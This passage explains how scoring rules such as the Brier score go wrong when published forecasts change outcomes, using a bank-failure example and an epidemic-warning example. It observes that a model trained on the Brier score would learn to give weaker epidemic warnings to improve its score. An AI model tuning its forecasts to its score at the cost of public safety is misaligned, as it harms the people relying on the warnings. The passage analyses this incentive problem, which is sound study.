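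The model can get a much better expected Brier score by forecasting 100%. The bank then fails 90% of the time, and the expected score is 0.10. Forecasting 0% also gives 0.10, because the bank then survives 90% of the time. The score is the same whether the forecast ruins the bank or saves it, although depositors are much better off if the bank survives. A calibration check would favour the 50% forecast, because half the banks then fail, while the other two forecasts are each off by ten percentage points.

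Suppose a forecast of an epidemic prompts people to prevent it, so that a forecast of q makes the chance of an epidemic 0.9 − 0.8q. A forecast of 100% is best for the public because it lowers the chance to 10%, but its expected Brier score is 0.90. A forecast of 50% gets the lowest (best) expected score, 0.25, but leaves a 50% chance of an epidemic. A model trained on the Brier score in this setting would learn to give weaker warnings.

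The evaluator can avoid these effects by keeping forecasts secret until the events resolve, but then people can't use the forecasts to make decisions. The alternative is to ask the forecaster what will happen if the forecast is published and what will happen if it isn't, but the evaluator can score only the answer for whichever of the two happens.
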